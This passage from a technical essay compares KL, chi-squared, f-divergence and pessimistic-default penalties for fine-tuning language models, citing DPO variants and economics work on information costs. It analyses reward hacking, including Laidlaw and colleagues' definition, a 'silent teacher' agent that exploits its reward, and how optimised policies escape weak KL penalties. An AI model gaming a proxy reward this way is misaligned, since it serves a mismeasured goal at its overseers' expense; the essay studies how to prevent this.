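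A limit on how much any response's probability can grow is far stronger than a KL penalty. If no response can become more than a thousand times as likely, an event stays below 1% as long as its default probability is below one in 100,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* also notes that such a cap, unlike a KL penalty, allows some real improvement when errors are heavy-tailed. For rewards between 0 and 1, the softmax rule itself caps growth at a factor of 148 when the coefficient is 0.2. With a coefficient of 0.01, the cap is exp(100), which is too large to be a limit in practice.

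The default would also have to make bad plans improbable, not just odd sentences. In *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum discussion, one participant argues that the penalty mostly prevents gibberish, and that a model could still exploit its reward in long, beautifully written paragraphs. The silent teacher example supports this, because the agent needed only a few unusual moves to change the whole conversation. A reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper suggested that such behavior might be easier to notice in a high-level summary than in the probabilities of individual words.

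These conditions must hold in situations outside the default model's training data, and after every round of training. If developers replace the default with the latest checkpoint at each stage, a limit of 10 nats per stage no longer bounds the distance from the original model.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic default. Suppose two models of a trusted person fit the data equally well. One gives the routine, ambitious and drastic actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.95, 0.05 and 0. An ordinary imitator averages the two and gives the drastic action a 0.5% probability, which the softmax rule with beta at 1 raises to 8.3%. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, 0.90, 0.05 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 5% of the time. No agent with a finite KL divergence from this default can take the drastic action on its own.

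This is a form of ambiguity aversion in which the uncertainty is about what the trusted person would do, not what the actions are worth. If the person's true policy is among the models considered, the pessimistic probabilities are never higher than the true ones, so a policy within a given number of nats of the pessimistic default is also within that many nats of the person's policy. Requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such a default for a large language model, so they could not test one.

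## Replacing KL with chi-squared and other divergences

Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to one half adds only 6.2 nats to a KL penalty. Machine learning researchers have therefore tried penalties that rise faster for actions the default policy rarely takes. Economists have also been replacing the standard information cost, because it fits human mistakes poorly, but their replacements apply to what an agent learns about the world rather than to what it does.

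### The best policy for any f-divergence

An f-divergence compares two policies through the ratio p(x)/p0(x) for each action. It applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to every ratio and averages the results under the default:

D(p, p0) = sum over x of p0(x) f( p(x)/p0(x) )

KL is the f-divergence with f(t) = t log t, and half the chi-squared divergence is the one with f(t) = (t − 1)²/2. The factor of one half makes the two nearly equal for small departures from the default.

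At the best policy, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. The marginal value of probability, U(x) − (1/beta) f′(p(x)/p0(x)), must therefore be the same number, lambda, for every action it takes, where f′ is the slope of f. Solving for p gives

p(x) = p0(x) g( beta (U(x) − lambda) )

where g is the inverse of f′ and lambda makes the probabilities add up to one. For KL, g is an exponential function and the result is the softmax rule. For half chi-squared, g(s) = 1 + s, so the policy is linear in utility:

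p(x) = p0(x) × max( 0, 1 + beta (U(x) − lambda) )

The maximum prevents negative probabilities. If every action keeps a positive probability, lambda is the average utility under the default, which is 0.12 in the three-action example. With beta at 1, the probabilities are 0.792, 0.169 and 0.039.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes alpha-divergences, which have a parameter alpha between 0 and 1. The divergence is the usual KL(p, p0) at alpha = 0 and forward KL, or KL(p0, p), at alpha = 1. Forward KL averages log(p0/p) under the default. Extending the formula to alpha = −1 gives half chi-squared. The table shows how often the agent takes the drastic action when beta is 1.

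| Penalty | Original stakes | Quadrupled stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Half chi-squared | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| KL | 14.9% | 99.6% |
| Alpha-divergence, alpha = 1/2 | 59% | 97% |
| Forward KL | 66% | 91% |

Forward KL mainly penalizes dropping actions that the default takes, so it does little to stop the drastic action from becoming common. But even when the stakes are quadrupled, the forward-KL agent takes the routine action 7.5% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the softmax agent.

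The chi-squared and KL agents differ in more than the overall strength of their penalties. Lowering beta to 0.48 makes the softmax agent take the drastic action 3.9% of the time too, but quadrupling the stakes then raises this to 68%. The chi-squared agent also turns to the drastic action when the stakes are high enough. At ten times the original stakes, it takes the drastic action 28% of the time and never takes the routine one, and at fifty times or more it takes only the drastic action.

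KL and chi-squared penalties differ greatly for very rare events. Raising an event's probability from a to b requires a chi-squared divergence of at least (b − a)²/(a(1 − a)), or about 250,000 for an increase from one in a million to one half. With beta at 1, a softmax agent would make that change for a utility gap of 13.8, whereas an agent with a half chi-squared penalty would need a gap of about 500,000. The large penalty on making rare events likely also protects against heavy-tailed reward errors, provided their variance is finite.

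Changing the divergence can also look like a change in tastes. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a formula for transforming rewards so that a KL penalty leads to the same policy as another f-divergence. In the example, a softmax agent with utilities of 0, 0.76 and 1.48 behaves exactly like the chi-squared agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 3. An observer could distinguish them by varying the stakes. If the stakes quadrupled, the softmax agent would need utilities of 0, 2.16 and 3.18 to match the chi-squared agent, but its utilities would actually be four times the original ones, which is much more.

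### What a correlation guarantees

The main argument for chi-squared comes from the ambiguity reading. Developers can measure how wrong a reward model is on responses from the default, but they need to know how wrong it will be on responses from the new policy. The two are related by a standard inequality. Moving from p0 to p can raise the average error by at most

(standard deviation of the error under p0) × √chi-squared(p, p0)

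A small KL divergence offers no such guarantee.

If every action keeps some probability, the linear policy changes the agent's average true utility from its default level by beta times the covariance between estimated and true utility under the default. The chi-squared agent therefore has the further advantage of doing better than its default whenever the two are positively correlated.

If the drastic action is really worth −2 and the other estimates are right, the correlation is only 0.15 and the default's average true utility is 0.070. The chi-squared agent with beta at 1 raises this average to 0.092, while the softmax agent lowers it to −0.117. Even the weaker softmax agent, with beta at 0.48, lowers it to 0.056. If the drastic action is worth −10, the correlation is negative and the chi-squared agent also does worse than its default.

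Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this idea to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a training reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. By this definition, the softmax agent above is reward hacking, while the chi-squared agent is not.

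Laidlaw and colleagues also compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there, instead of the action probabilities that the usual KL penalty compares. For example, a driver who takes one unusual exit and then drives normally has made only one unusual choice, but spends the rest of the trip on roads that the default never uses. Similarly, the teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment needed only a few unusual moves to silence a whole conversation.

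They tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model. Penalties on occupancy measures led to higher true rewards in every setting, while penalties on actions were hard to tune in some. Chi-squared was also less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient. But the method needs a second network to estimate the occupancy divergence, and Liu and colleagues found that robustness depends heavily on how accurate such estimates are.

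Liu and colleagues worked out the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Let R be the proxy reward, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the default. The agent then maximizes

r E_p[R] − √(1 − r²) × √( chi-squared(p, p0) − E_p[R]² )

Subtracting E_p[R]² removes the penalty for changes that simply follow the proxy, since the correlation guarantees that these help on average.

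In the three-action example, the best policy for any positive correlation below about 0.88 therefore never takes the routine action, takes the ambitious one 75% of the time and takes the drastic one 25% of the time. This agent moves much further from its default than the softmax agent does, even though it prepares for the worst reward consistent with the correlation. If the drastic action is worth −2, this policy averages 0.25, the best result so far.

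### Fine-tuning with a chi-squared penalty

Wang and colleagues extended direct preference optimization (DPO) to other divergences by replacing the logarithm in its reward, (1/beta) log(p/p0), with the slope f′. Their derivation requires that the best policy never reduce a response's probability to zero, which rules out pure chi-squared. In their experiments, the usual KL penalty aligned responses best with people's preferences but made them less varied than the alternatives did.

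Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) got around the restriction in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by adding a KL penalty to half the chi-squared divergence. This changes one line of DPO code, replacing log(p/p0) with p/p0 + log(p/p0). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the coefficient is 0.01, no response can become more than 101 times as likely as under the default, whereas the limit with KL alone is exp(100).

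They prove that the trained model does nearly as well as any policy that the training data cover well. Its true reward falls short of that policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data and C is one plus the policy's chi-squared divergence from the default. In the three-action example, C is 11 for always taking the ambitious action and 100 for always taking the drastic one, so the same guarantee takes about nine times as much data for the second policy. The corresponding bound for standard DPO depends on the largest C among the policies the model could represent.

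The constants in the theorem are far too large for planning a dataset. The number of comparisons includes a factor of exp(4 × the maximum reward), which is about 163,000 if the maximum reward is 3. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this factor disappears if the data also include accurate ratings of how much better the preferred response is. Better evidence about rewards can therefore help more than changing the penalty.

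Huang and colleagues illustrate the penalty's effect with an example. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and half of the default's responses are a safe answer worth 0.5. Two rare answers each appear once in 2,000 responses on average. One is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, like all the remaining responses. Neither rare answer appears in the data 14% of the time, and the training method may then pick the wrong one as the best. If it does, softmax with beta at 32 produces the wrong answer almost every time, but half chi-squared does so less than 1% of the time. A better choice of beta would let softmax give the safe answer 94% of the time, so this case alone isn't decisive. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no beta works well for DPO.

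They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline, and the table shows how often the fine-tuned model won.

| KL or mixed coefficient | Passes through the data | Chi-squared plus KL | Standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

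A weak penalty or long training harms the chi-squared version much less. But the same coefficient gives a stronger penalty in the third column, because there it multiplies chi-squared as well as KL. The best results of the two methods differ by less than the standard error, so the experiment shows that chi-squared makes tuning easier but doesn't show that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

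The guarantee also assumes that the compared responses came from the default. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that this assumption is often false. For example, the widely used UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose response probabilities developers can't look up. A response that is rare under the default may be common in the data, and a chi-squared penalty will penalize it as if its reward were uncertain, even though the data contain plenty of evidence about it.

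Their alternative trains several models on separate parts of the data, takes the lowest adjusted probability that any of them gives to each response, and rescales the results. A response becomes likely only if the models agree on it. This resembles Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator, but the disagreement here is about which responses people prefer. The method improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. However, the proof covers only a finite list of prompts and responses, and generating a response takes longer when the models disagree.

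Wu and colleagues studied training that keeps collecting new comparisons as the model improves. Their analysis suggests that adding chi-squared to KL also makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the estimated rewards. If a response is already ten times as likely as under the default, a small reward error changes its probability 1/21 as much with their mixed penalty as with KL, and ten times as much with forward KL as with KL. (These figures ignore the rescaling that keeps the probabilities summing to one.) Total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds for all the divergences they cover, but the bound is lower for the mixed penalty.

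Simulations with ten actions gave the same ranking. However, Wu and colleagues measured each policy's shortfall using its own penalized objective, so a smaller shortfall doesn't necessarily mean better responses. They didn't test a language model.

### What the stronger penalty gives up

If the drastic action really is worth 3, the chi-squared agent misses most of the benefit. With beta at 1, its average utility is 0.29, while the softmax agent's is 0.63. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) raises the same objection to divergence penalties in general, including those that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. A penalized policy can come close to the best true reward only if the default or the proxy reward is good enough, and weakening the penalty lets the policy exploit the proxy's mistakes.

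A better reward model can make the penalty unnecessary. Xu and colleagues found that a KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model but made them worse with their pessimistic one. They didn't test chi-squared, but a stronger penalty would presumably worsen results with the pessimistic model even more.

Staying near the default also slows learning. An agent that takes the drastic action 3.9% of the time needs about 26 attempts, on average, to see its result once, while the softmax agent needs about seven. Some methods add an exploration bonus to the reward model's training to speed this up. Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that a common kind of bonus fails because it includes the same divergence penalty as the policy's objective. The bonus has no effect on the policy under KL, and it pulls the policy back towards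 the default under several other divergences, including chi-squared. They propose a bonus that corrects for the default's probabilities, and report better results with it across several divergences and language models.

Chi-squared divergence can grow exponentially with the length of a response, because one plus the divergence multiplies over independent choices, whereas KL divergences add. Suppose a model departs from its default by a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at every token, independently of the earlier tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence is about 5 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 21,000. Developers who use chi-squared therefore have to decide whether to apply the penalty to tokens or to whole responses, and the same coefficient can have very different effects in the two cases.

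### Costs of learning about the world

In rational inattention, an agent that already knows its utilities always takes the drastic action, whatever the information cost. The chi-squared agent also knows its utilities but takes that action only 3.9% of the time. Replacing the mutual-information (Shannon) cost is therefore different from replacing the KL penalty on actions.

In the ball-counting experiments, people's accuracy rose more slowly with the reward than the Shannon cost predicts. They also made more mistakes when two states looked alike, which the Shannon cost does not predict. The broadest replacement is the class of posterior-separable costs, which use any suitable convex measure of how far, on average, learning moves the agent's beliefs from its prior. The Shannon cost is the case where that measure is KL.

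A posterior-separable cost can account for the slow response to rewards if it rises steeply as beliefs approach certainty. But with two equally likely states and symmetric payoffs, some cost of this kind can fit any pattern of accuracy that rises with the reward. To test such a cost, an experimenter therefore has to fit it in one problem and then predict choices in another, for example after changing the prior.

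*Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* (Hébert and Woodford, 2021) addresses the other fault. It groups similar states into overlapping neighborhoods and assigns an information cost to telling apart the states within each one. Distinguishing 49 red balls from 51 can then be harder than distinguishing 40 from 60, and accuracy can rise gradually as the count moves away from 50.

*The Cost of Information* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) starts from the principle that two independent observations of the same kind should cost twice as much as one. The Shannon cost violates this principle. If a single look identifies one of two equally likely states correctly 75% of the time, it provides 0.131 nats of information. A second, independent look takes as much effort but adds only 0.099 nats, because it partly repeats what the agent already knows. The paper instead uses a weighted sum of the KL divergences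 between the signals the agent would see in different states. The weights can be larger for similar states, so this cost can also make similar states harder to tell apart.

However, it does little to explain the slow response to rewards. Over the range of rewards in Dean and Neligh's experiment, the implied price of information still rises 11.5-fold, compared with about 12-fold under the Shannon cost.

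Using the distance between states doesn't always help either. The Wasserstein distance between two beliefs is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. If a limit on learning restricted this distance, telling 49 red balls from 51 would use up less of the limit than telling 40 from 60. People find the first task harder, though such a limit might suit an agent for whom small errors don't matter.

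### Which theory should choose the penalty?

For penalties on actions, the information-cost reading supports KL, because only KL adds up over steps of deliberation. The earlier cost of 1/p − 1 is the drastic action's chi-squared divergence, and it fell from 99 to 18 when the agent chose that action in two steps. An agent with a chi-squared penalty could therefore lower its penalty just by describing one decision as two. The case for KL is less clear for learning, because the Shannon cost adds up over the stages of an inquiry but not over repeated independent observations.

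The ambiguity reading doesn't favor any one divergence. The right penalty depends on what the designer knows about the reward errors under the default:

| What the designer knows | Most that moving to p can add to the average error |
|---|---|
| The errors' standard deviation is at most s | s × √chi-squared(p, p0) |
| No error is larger than c in either direction | c × the sum of all changes in probability |
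| Errors are never negative and average h | h × (the largest ratio p/p0 − 1) |

The assumption in the second row leads to abrupt changes in behavior. If no error in the three-action example can exceed 1.5, moving probability from the routine action to the drastic one can do no more harm than the gain of 3. An agent using this penalty keeps its default when c is above 1.5 and always takes the drastic action when c is below 1. The assumption in the last row caps the ratio p/p0, as the quantilizer does.

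Each divergence also implies a different imaginary adversary, who incurs a penalty for lowering the agent's payoffs. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) lists the convex conjugates of common divergences, which determine the size of this penalty. It grows exponentially with the reduction under KL and quadratically under chi-squared. With beta at 1, lowering the drastic action's payoff by 10 incurs a penalty of 220 under KL but only 0.6 under half chi-squared. The KL agent therefore treats an overestimate of 10 as almost impossible, while the chi-squared agent takes it seriously.

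The standard deviation in the first row is also easier to estimate than the exponential average that defines the robust set for KL. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except for one response in a million, which it overrates by 100 points. If the developers sampled 10,000 responses, they would almost certainly miss the error and estimate the standard deviation as 0, when it is really 0.1. With beta at 1, they would estimate the average of exp(error) as 1, when it is about 10³⁷.
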